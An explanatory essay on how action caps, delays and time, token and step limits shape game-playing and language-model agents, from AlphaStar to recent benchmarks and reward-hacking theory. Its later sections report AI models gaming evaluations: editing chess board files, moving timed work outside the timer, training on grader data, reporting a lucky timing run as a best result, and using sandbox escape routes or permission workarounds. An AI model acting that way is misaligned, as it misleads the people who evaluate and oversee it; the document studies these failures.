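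DeepMind had evidence that AlphaStar's strategies changed during training. Early agents favored risky rushes, such as attacking at once with photon cannons, which are defensive buildings. Later agents gave these up and built larger economies, or sacrificed two flying units to disrupt the opponent's workers. TLO said that AlphaStar radically changed well-known strategies and had shown him some he hadn't thought of.

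The variety that TLO and MaNa saw is weak evidence that any single agent could change its plans. According to Korzekwa, they faced a different agent in each of their 11 games, including the one MaNa won. Training had rewarded each agent for using its own set of units, so the players would have met different armies even if no agent changed its plans.

The critics' strongest evidence was the speed of AlphaStar's combat bursts. Korzekwa also surveyed friends and colleagues, and the 20 whose answers he used rated peak action rate and camera control as the two most important factors in the games against MaNa. The survey shows what informed viewers believed, but few of them could have measured either factor. MaNa gave more revealing evidence after the match, when he said he had realized how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. If AlphaStar rarely made such mistakes,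 its mechanical advantage made some of his strategies useless, whether or not it also planned better.

One contributor to the online discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster* doubted that AlphaStar could beat humans under any action cap that applied equally to both sides. The contributor also suspected that some of the team had been dishonest or willfully ignorant in presenting the speed chart. DeepMind's later correction confirms that the chart needed explaining but doesn't show why the first version was misleading. The doubt about equal caps was easier to test than the suspicion about the team.

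### The Grandmaster ladder

In AlphaStar's final evaluation on the public ladder, with a camera and the tighter cap, the Protoss agent won 25 of its 30 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each. All three reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region.

StarCraft II's own count of effective actions per minute shows how the two sides compared:

| Race | AlphaStar: average | Humans: average | AlphaStar: 99.9th percentile | Humans: 99.9th percentile |
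|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar's agents were slightly faster than people on average, but their peak speed was lower. So AlphaStar could beat most strong players at roughly equal speed, which answers much of the contributor's doubt. It still had other advantages, such as exact attack timers, and its effective actions may have been better aimed or timed than human ones.

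The agents trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, and the final agents averaged 6,053. If both versions played under the same cap, the agent became much stronger without becoming less restricted, as OpenAI Five did after its delay was raised. But training could have improved the agent's precision within the cap as well as its plans.

The professionals who advised DeepMind praised both AlphaStar's strategy and its mechanics. In DeepMind's October announcement, TLO said that AlphaStar was very skilled at assessing its strategic position and picked exactly the right time to fight or withdraw. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said it had the reflexes and speed of the best professionals but strategies entirely its own. MaNa enjoyed the games, though he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

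Ladder players found some of those weaknesses too. In the replays Korzekwa examined, the apparent AlphaStar agents crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single well-placed enemy, and kept using a strategy after it had stopped working. Lowko, a streamer from the top 2% of players, beat a suspected AlphaStar account that flew workers into his base to fight when the game was already lost. Korzekwa wrote before DeepMind published its final results, so earlier versions may have made some of these errors.

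Failing to change a losing plan is a strategic error that human bot-testers had complained about for years. AlphaStar could reach Grandmaster despite this error because strong control and a good standard plan win many single games. The ladder test also gave opponents little chance to exploit the error, because they didn't know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't measure how AlphaStar would do against people who could study it over repeated games.

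### TStarBot-X

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes a Tencent agent that used AlphaStar's general approach with far less computing power. It played only Zerg, on one map and without a camera. Against people, it averaged 196 effective actions per minute and peaked at 519, both lower than the figures for AlphaStar's Zerg agent. It won all 24 games against two Master players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

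The Grandmasters said the agent used diverse strategies across matches, ran its economy professionally and perfectly placed its overlords, which serve as scouts. The one who beat it also said it was bad at multitasking and at dealing with an opponent who multitasked. This is surprising, because an agent that can watch the whole map should have a mechanical advantage at multitasking. But an agent doesn't always learn in training to use the advantages it has.

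Some of the match-to-match variety that was praised may have come from the agent's instructions. In half the games, Han and colleagues gave the agent a randomly chosen summary of a human strategy to follow.

Their training experiments give more evidence about where diversity comes from. They first copied AlphaStar's league at a smaller scale. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of units. They then started some exploiters from versions trained on human games with particular units or strategies, such as a worker rush. They also let exploiters keep improving at points where AlphaStar would have reset them. The new exploiters produced a much wider range of units, buildings and upgrades, and the main agent became stronger.

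Han and colleagues broadened the agent's play by changing its training opponents rather than tightening its speed limit. A roughly human action rate had not been enough to prevent narrow play. The agent still had one large advantage over people because it wasn't restricted to a camera view, so the results don't show how it would play with a fully humanlike interface.

### Measuring strategy apart from execution

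Since 2025, researchers have developed better ways to measure strategy. *DSGBench* reports resources collected per minute, the share of relevant technologies researched and the share of attempted commands that succeeded, alongside the agent's speed. Readers can use these figures to spot an agent that has good control but a weak economy. The figures don't fully separate planning from execution, because an agent that directs its workers more efficiently also collects more resources.

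Another approach is to build games that call for a particular kind of strategy. *RTSGameBench* (2026) has five such mini-games for vision-language models, including one about inferring the opponent's plans and one about working with an ally. Five people, who weren't told what each game was meant to test, rated how strongly it called for each skill. The intended skills averaged 4.52 out of 5 and the others 2.22. These ratings are good evidence of what the games demand, but an agent could still win one in an unintended way.

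An agent's plans also don't reliably show what it will do. *JEV-Star* (2026), which pairs a language model's planning with a fast StarCraft II controller, compared a plan with the buildings the agent made. The plan suggested expanding to a second base at about 19 workers, but the agent did so with 22. The paper also shows that an agent can fight better and still rarely win. On 35 maps that test unit control, a new method raised the average share of the enemy force destroyed from 16.5% to 37.7%, but wins rose only from 3 to 7 out of 105.

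*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part agent for MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research. A "strategist" chooses commands about the economy, the army and the workers, and an "executor" moves the units. Each command has a measurable definition of success, and training aimed for an 80% success rate.

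They then checked whether the commands really changed play. They ran pairs of games from the same random seed, gave a different command in one of them, and compared what happened next:

| Command | Success rate in training | Measurement | Without the command | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the economy | 82% | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Build heavy units | 75% | Share of new army | 0% | 100% |
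| Attack | 79% | Army's position on the map | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass with workers | 79% | Share of workers in enemy half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The agent usually met the formal definitions of "attack" and "harass", but in the paired games neither command measurably moved its units toward the enemy. A designer who counted successful commands would have concluded that the agent had two strategies, though comparing the paired games revealed neither.

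The two-part agent won 97% of games against one of the strongest unfamiliar opponents and 34% against another, while a single network trained on the same budget won 55% and 1%. Choosing commands to suit the opponent may explain much of the difference, but the executor was also trained differently.

Leenders and colleagues measured strategy but didn't vary a speed limit. Simmons and colleagues compared agents with and without human delays in a landing game, but they measured thruster control rather than planning.

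### A test that would separate the two

A better experiment would combine DeepMind's range of limits with these newer measurements. Researchers would train agents under several speed caps, with both normal and clumsy aim, and repeat each training run several times. Every agent would play the same number of games, enough for its strength to stop rising. If a tighter cap led to richer strategies even with normal aim, the cap alone would be enough to produce them. If it did so only with clumsy aim, the agents with normal aim had been using precision as a substitute.

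Paired games could show how well each agent adapts to its opponent. The designer would replay the same position from the same seed, change the enemy army that the agent scouts, and see whether the agent builds a different army in response. This test is useful because an agent can use many openings and still ignore what its opponent is doing.

The designer could also build each agent in two parts and swap the executors. The strategists would choose what to build and when to attack, while a shared executor controlled the units. Using both a fast and a slow executor would help, since some plans are good only for one of them. These invented win rates show why:

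| Strategist trained under | With a fast executor | With a slow executor |
|---|---|---|
| A loose cap | 60% | 40% |
| A tight cap | 50% | 55% |

Here the tight cap has produced plans that suit slow control but are not better in general. If the tight-cap strategist won more with both executors, the cap would have improved its strategy more broadly. If it won no more with either executor, but the complete agent was as strong as before, the designer should check whether execution explains that strength.

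## Limits on time, steps and tools for language-model agents

Designers also put interface constraints on agents built from language models, but the limits count different things. A language-model agent writes out its reasoning and its next command in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A surrounding program carries out the command and returns the result, which completes one step. Each limit is meant to elicit a particular ability:

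| Limit on | Ability it is meant to elicit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Choosing actions that achieve a lot | Long reasoning before each step, or one step that starts a whole program |
| Tokens | Reasoning efficiently | Handing the work to programs, which run without producing tokens |
| Running time | Deciding well in the time available | Faster computers, parallel work, and preparation before the clock starts |
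| Commands | Solving the task by the intended means | Combining permitted commands to get a forbidden result |

An agent scored under such a limit might do much better under a looser one. In 2026, outside testers gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights. Anthropic, which makes the model, calls the results a lower bound because the time limit allowed only a few experiments. But the model also tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, so more time alone might not have been enough.

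### Games that wait for the agent

Unlike AlphaStar, which its designers had to slow down, large language models are often too slow for real-time games. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was too slow in League of Legends. According to *AutoPILOT* (2026), most game agents therefore still pause the game while the model writes its answer.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured how much this helps on 180 tasks from six types of simple game, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons at length and took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, which scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing out an answer and took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six game types when the games were paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

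In one Snake game, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, and the agent took 824 milliseconds to choose a left turn. The turn was safe on the board the agent had seen, but the snake had since moved, and the turn killed it. If the agent took 19 seconds to respond, the snake would make about 28 moves between decisions.

Speed alone did not produce the best score. The fastest of the 13 models in the main comparison responded in a quarter of a second, about as fast as a person, and scored 7.42. The best score was 16.62, from a model that took 0.82 seconds.

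The fastest models may no longer need games to pause while they respond. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compares paused and running versions of the GameWorld browser games for seven models with response times of 0.37 to 1.14 seconds. Letting the games run changed scores by between −6.7 and +3.4 points, and every change was smaller than two standard errors. But even with the games paused, the best of these models averaged only 40.9% progress, so poor decisions probably limited them more than slow ones.

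A designer who doesn't want to pause the game while a model thinks has to decide how much game time the thinking uses. If the game runs in real time, the score depends partly on the computer that runs the model. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this with a "token clock", which converts tokens into game time at the same rate for every model. If the rate were 100 tokens a second, a 500-token answer would take five seconds of game time, whether the computer needed two seconds or ten. The token clock rewards brief reasoning, but a small model gains nothing from producing each token faster.

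*OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during each response, then advances it by however long the model took. In matches between models, this left each player about 18 actions instead of about 42, so the time limit also acted as a step limit. Many matches ended in low-scoring draws. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 did worse under this rule than when thinking took no game time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better.

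Agents can also learn to act under time pressure. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) argues that agents trained in games that pause while they think transfer poorly to games that keep running. Its method starts training in slow games and gradually speeds them up. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), as time pressure rose, an agent that combined quick reactions with longer planning outperformed agents that did only one.

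A slow model can also think outside the game. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test alternatives in paused copies, and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, although GPT-6.1-sol took no part in the games. A designer may accept this, since people prepare for fast games in much the same way, but the score then reflects advice worked out in advance as well as reasoning under pressure.

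Some agents surveyed in *AutoPILOT* pair a slow model with a fast layer, such as a script or a set of prepared reflexes. A script can respond in every frame, so such a language-model agent could be as fast as the old StarCraft bots. A cap on the model's steps wouldn't prevent this, because a single step can start a script that sends thousands of commands.

### Winning by another route

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI risk research group, asked language models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which are trained to reason before they answer, faced losing positions and, in a substantial fraction of trials, edited the files that recorded the position instead of playing on. The rules of chess limited the models' moves but not their access to these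 files. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack this training, tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that some models, especially o3, often exploited details of the scoring in research engineering tasks instead of solving them as intended. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, published an attempt to reproduce the finding on one task where METR had found very high rates of exploitation. The agent had to shorten the running time of a script that trains a model, without noticeably changing the trained model. The designers wanted a more efficient script, but they scored its measured running time, which a program can reduce without doing less work.

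One of Anthropic's own tests timed one part of a training program. Claude Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. In another test, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded flagged runs from the final scores, and people checked the highest-scoring runs.

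The same model also exploited random variation in timing measurements. When a user asked it to speed up a program, it finished by running about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. The program hadn't become any faster, and the apparent 1.4% gain came from choosing the luckiest run. Limiting the number of measurements or scoring the median would have made this harder.

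Exploits like these can make an agent's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours |
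| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting every exploit as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, and nobody knows whether it could have. Excluding the exploits removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes attempted a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. More capable models didn't do so more often, and AISI suggests that a model's training matters more than its ability.

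Some recent models ignore or bypass limits less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, though monitoring still caught rare cases of it working around permission checks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests that deliberately left a way out of the permitted environment, Mythos 5 used it in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside tests.

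### Trained habits and reasoned exploits

A language model can pick up habits in training, much as AlphaStar could learn to save its actions for fights. But it can also read the program that times its work, see what the timer doesn't measure, and exploit the gap on its first attempt.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested both influences in eight settings they built, where a model could score well by doing something its designers didn't want. In one, the model has to summarize a set of articles, but one file is empty, and the grader checks only that every answer has the right format. In another, it can meet its sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

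To measure the effect of training, they compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the trained model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. We would expect the larger increase in coding if the models had learned the exploits in training, which included many coding problems, but they might also have generalized from harmless reasoning. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the untrained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

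More reasoning during the task had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison exploited the settings more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Two Claude models cheated at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other reasoning level. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In other cases, the written reasoning raised the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

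If training has reinforced an exploit, the designer can look for it in the training records, correct the tasks that rewarded it, and train again. Cutting the agent's token budget probably won't help, because the agent needs little reasoning to repeat a learned exploit. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, sometimes wrote code that handled only particular test cases, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's view that this came at least partly from training that had rewarded the same behavior.

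An agent may work out an exploit during the task that never appeared in training, so the designer can't find it in the training records. The designer has to check each new task for ways around the limit and watch what the agent does. A larger token budget may also give the agent more chances to find an exploit. But an agent that reasons about its options can take a clearly stated rule into account.

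Training and reasoning can both contribute to a single exploit, since training may make a model more inclined to look for loopholes while the model finds a particular one by reasoning. To separate the two effects, a designer could build a new task with a loophole unlike any in the training tasks, and test the model with and without reasoning. If the model finds the loophole only when allowed to reason, a trained habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

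### Unclear instructions

Some of these results may be due to unclear instructions rather than disregard for them. One critic of the chess study pointed out that the models had permission to use the files and that their instructions encouraged them to look around. Nothing protected the files, and nobody had told the models they were in a tournament. In the critic's view, editing the board was an unexpected way to carry out an ambiguous instruction. METR also thinks the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. AISI found that models often described their shortcuts as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

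Changing the instructions is a direct way to test this. In a simulated customer-service task, Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make a change that company policy didn't allow. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the behavior disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to forbid every way of making the change, including indirect ones. Anthropic had praised the workaround as creative problem solving but acknowledged that it could count as gaming the rules in other contexts.

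Clearer wording doesn't always work so well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or letting them give up, substantially reduced the exploits but didn't eliminate them. Anthropic tested a similar instruction on tasks with no legitimate solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its findings, gives the share of attempts in which the models cheated:

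| Model and task | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6, using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction helped in three of the four comparisons. A misunderstanding could explain the cheating that stopped, but is a less convincing explanation for the cheating that continued. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks, where an agent can succeed honestly.

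Designers of language-model agents can tell the agent what a limit is for, which AlphaStar's designers couldn't do. This lets them rule out workarounds that nobody has thought to list. But unlike AlphaStar's cap, an instruction works only if the agent follows it.

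## Why optimisation finds what a constraint omits

Even a limit that the agent can't break, such as AlphaStar's action cap, does nothing to make it win by the skill its designer had in mind. There is a general argument that a well-trained agent will win in some other way:

1. A constraint limits measured quantities, such as commands per minute.
2. The intended skill is not identical to any setting of those quantities.
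3. Training rewards every route to winning in proportion to its return.
4. Some route that the constraint doesn't measure returns more than the intended skill.

Therefore the agent takes that route.

### Testing the premises

A rate cap or a fixed delay, by definition, limits a measured quantity. Other constraints fit this description less well. A simulated arm slows every long movement without anyone having listed them, and a rule written in words can forbid every way of reaching a result.

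Whether any setting of the limits can capture the intended skill depends on what the designer wants. A cap on commands is enough if the aim is a match played at a human rate of commands. But no cap can guarantee, even in principle, that an agent wins by planning, because equally fast agents can win for different reasons.

The reward is the same however the agent wins, but training can reinforce only what the agent has tried, and it tries some things much more often than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about programs that evolve solutions by repeatedly varying the best ones so far. In one, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that drove toward a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently toward it, but some robots spun toward it in loops. A huge range of settings produces spinning, while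 gentle steering requires a delicate balance, so the search was much more likely to find spinning. An agent that starts by imitating people is instead biased toward the human ways of winning it begins with.

The argument depends most on the claim that some route the constraint doesn't measure helps an agent more than the intended skill does. This is an empirical question for each game. In chess without a clock, a program gains nothing by moving faster. In StarCraft, AlphaStar's fights against MaNa suggest that fast, precise control helped it a lot, but nobody has measured how much it helped compared with planning.

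Even if all the premises hold, it doesn't follow that the agent will abandon the intended skill. That happens only if that skill and the unmeasured route compete for the agent's effort, and the unmeasured route keeps returning more however much the agent uses it. If returns diminish, the agent divides its effort, and it follows only that the agent will put more into the unmeasured route than the designer wants.

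### Three forms of leak

An agent can get around a limit on an average when the limited quantity is worth more at some moments than at others. For example, an agent with a rate cap can gain by saving its actions for fights, and AlphaStar's bursts fit this pattern. A limit on average precision can fail in the same way. An agent that has to miss by at least 20 pixels on average can place every tenth click perfectly if it misses by 23 pixels with the other nine.

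An agent can also obey a limit exactly and still defeat its purpose, because the limit measures only a stand-in for what the designer cared about. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) sought many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could switch gaits after an injury. It described each gait by the share of time each foot touched the ground, using one of five values from 0 to 100% for each foot, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A search in a simulator looked for the fastest gait for every combination and found about 13,000.

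Lehman and colleagues describe a search for ways a six-legged robot could walk with different combinations of foot contact, measured as the percentage of time each foot touched the ground. One combination was 0% for all six feet, which the team running the search assumed no gait could achieve. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't count.

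The elbow gait did no harm, since the researchers wanted variety and got an extra way of walking. But a designer who had limited foot contact to make the robot jump would have failed to get that result. A cap on processor time failed more seriously for the users of GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it. They wanted to prevent runaway computation, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using no processor time and doing no work.

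The remaining kind of leak is a channel that nobody measured. In another of the collection's experiments, a robot arm had to learn to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled its gripper so it could no longer open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the fingers apart and ended up held firmly between them, which let the arm carry it to a wide range of positions. The researchers had stopped the gripper from moving itself, but its fingers could still move when pushed.

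Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts this kind of substitution. If a designer excludes what an agent considers the best option, the next best may be the most similar option that the exclusion doesn't cover. When the arm could no longer open its fingers in the usual way, the search found another way.

An unmeasured channel can also be something the designer doesn't consider part of the game. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed.

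These stories are good evidence that such leaks exist but poor evidence of how common they are. The editors picked the best of 90 submissions about surprising results, and researchers had no reason to send in cases where a limit had worked.

### What happens to whatever a reward omits

The main theorems concern what a designer omits from the agent's reward, not from its constraints. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so the robot can eventually raise one only by lowering another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to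 raise an included attribute, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that the system's score counts only revenue and engagement, that no value can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

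| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first and then loses more than the initial gain, while the system's score rises throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that the designer's total can eventually fall below any given level. This requires that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical conditions, it is enough that each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to raise, the more of it there is. If the robot can leave the unmentioned attributes untouched, any gain in its score is a real gain for the designer.

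Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion for an agent that partly shares the designer's values. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and gives quality i a weight of

λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i

where w_i is how much the designer values the quality, r_i is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. For a quality that the evaluation leaves out, r_i is zero. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into such qualities than the designer would want, and normally puts in less.

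Suppose the designer values two qualities at 1 each, the evaluation rewards only one of them, also at 1, and λ is one half. The agent's weights are then 1 for the evaluated quality and 0.5 for the other. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality and 20% on the other. The designer would prefer an even split, but the agent's split lowers the total value of the work to the designer by only about 5%. Wang and Huang call this distortion a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, but a distortion that can't be avoided can still be small.

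Interface constraints differ from these models in two ways. First, the agent in the models sacrifices an attribute that the reward omits, whereas a game-playing agent moves its effort into a channel that the limits omit, as in the ten-unit example. Second, good plans win games, so training supports strategy to some extent, whereas the recommendation system gained nothing from diversity. A game-playing agent therefore has less reason to drive strategy to its minimum. But strategy still competes for resources, as attributes do in the models. If it shares a training budget with a channel that returns more, it will tend to get less effort than the designer wants.

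### When a reward can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a stand-in, or *proxy*, for the true reward is safe to optimize. They call the two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. In a game, the proxy might be winning and the true reward might be winning by good planning.

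Whether an agent can raise its reward while doing worse at what its owner wants depends on which policies it may use. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally but rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight policies, and no switch between them raises its reward while reducing the number of clean rooms. Now suppose it can clean each room with any probability. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, it averages a reward of 0.4 and 1.4 clean rooms. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time, its average reward rises to 0.5 and the average number of clean rooms falls to 0.5.

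Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the permitted policies have some "volume", which roughly means that the agent can vary all its action probabilities slightly. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

The proof is simplest for an agent that can choose a policy at random before each game. Suppose one policy, Top, is best on both rewards and another, Bottom, is worst on both. A third, Odd, gets 60% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but only 50% of the way on the true reward. An agent that plays Top in 55% of its games and Bottom in the rest gets 55% of the way on both. Switching from this mixture to Odd raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such switches are impossible only if every policy gets the same percentage of the way from worst to best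 on both rewards.

Allowing only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because these policies still fill a volume in the space of policies. But if the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy always exists that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimization.

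An interface constraint limits the set of policies, but usually in a way that doesn't help. Under AlphaStar's cap, the agent could still vary the probabilities of its permitted actions, so the set of policies still had volume. Even a finite set guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and winning may not be one. The theorems also assume a finite environment and a true reward that depends only on states and actions, and "winning by planning" may be too vague to express as such a reward.

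A hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition of hackability counts every pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. For example, Skalse and colleagues say an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even though doing so would earn low proxy reward and high true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive and argues that a good definition should count behaviour as hacking only if its true reward falls below a threshold. For a game-playing agent, the threshold could be how well it planned before reinforcement learning.

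### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Their basic model suits constraints well, because it has a regulator who permits only states in which some measure passes a threshold. Applied to games, the four mechanisms might work like this:

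| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a measure also selects for its errors | The agent with the most wins under a cap probably has an unusually large mechanical advantage as well as good plans |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal come apart outside the usual range | Average speed is a fair guide to how fast people fight, but not to how fast an agent fights if it rests in between |
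| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal | People who win with few commands probably plan well, but capping an agent's commands doesn't make it plan |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal exploits the measure | A language model reads a timing program and moves its work outside the timed part |

The damage from regressional errors depends on how large the rare ones are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting for the measure does little harm. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest-scoring cases mostly have large errors, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result. A bug that wins the game outright, like the distant tic-tac-toe move, is one of these large errors.

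Extremal failures are harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares them to extrapolating beyond the data, because behavior can change sharply once optimization leaves the ordinary range. A designer who tested a cap only on human players or weak agents might therefore see nothing wrong with it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how training on a proxy reward can start to lower the true reward. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. But when training reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the new direction may lower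 the true reward.

A limit on average speed rules out some of the ways an agent could play. Once the agent reaches the limit, training changes its play in whatever ways still produce more wins without exceeding it. These changes may improve the agent's planning or make its clicks more exact.

### Finite interfaces, diminishing returns and weak training

A game interface has a finite number of inputs, so a designer could in principle list the channels and cap them all. Wang and Huang accept that their result fails if the evaluation covers every quality, but they consider such coverage unrealistic for general AI. It is more realistic for a game, where the designer needs to cap only the channels that yield more than the intended skill does.

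But new channels can arise from combinations of inputs. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of the pairs of tools available to an agent interact in ways that need separate checks. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the tools roughly quadruples the checks. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, it covers a shrinking share of these interactions. This problem is more serious for a language-model agent that can write programs than for an agent with a Melee controller, where most buttons do one simple thing. Even a single input can be enough, though, since the tic-tac-toe player crashed its opponents using only the position of its next move.

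Diminishing returns protect the intended skill only partly. Wang and Huang assume diminishing returns for every quality, and their agent still neglects the qualities that the evaluation omits. It abandons a quality altogether only if even the first bit of effort on it is worth too little. A designer can therefore expect some strategy, but less than they wanted. Diminishing returns can also work against the designer. If each extra bit of speed is worth less to the designer than the last, an agent that keeps adding speed at the expense of strategy does more damage with every step.

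A weakly trained agent may not exploit a leak, because it may never find it. OpenAI Five, for example, never learned to choose the exact frame for its actions, although its interface allowed this. In tests on small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that pursuing a proxy reward eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. This became more likely as they optimised harder. According to Skalse and colleagues, a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found reward hacking in five of nine settings with deliberately constructed proxy rewards.

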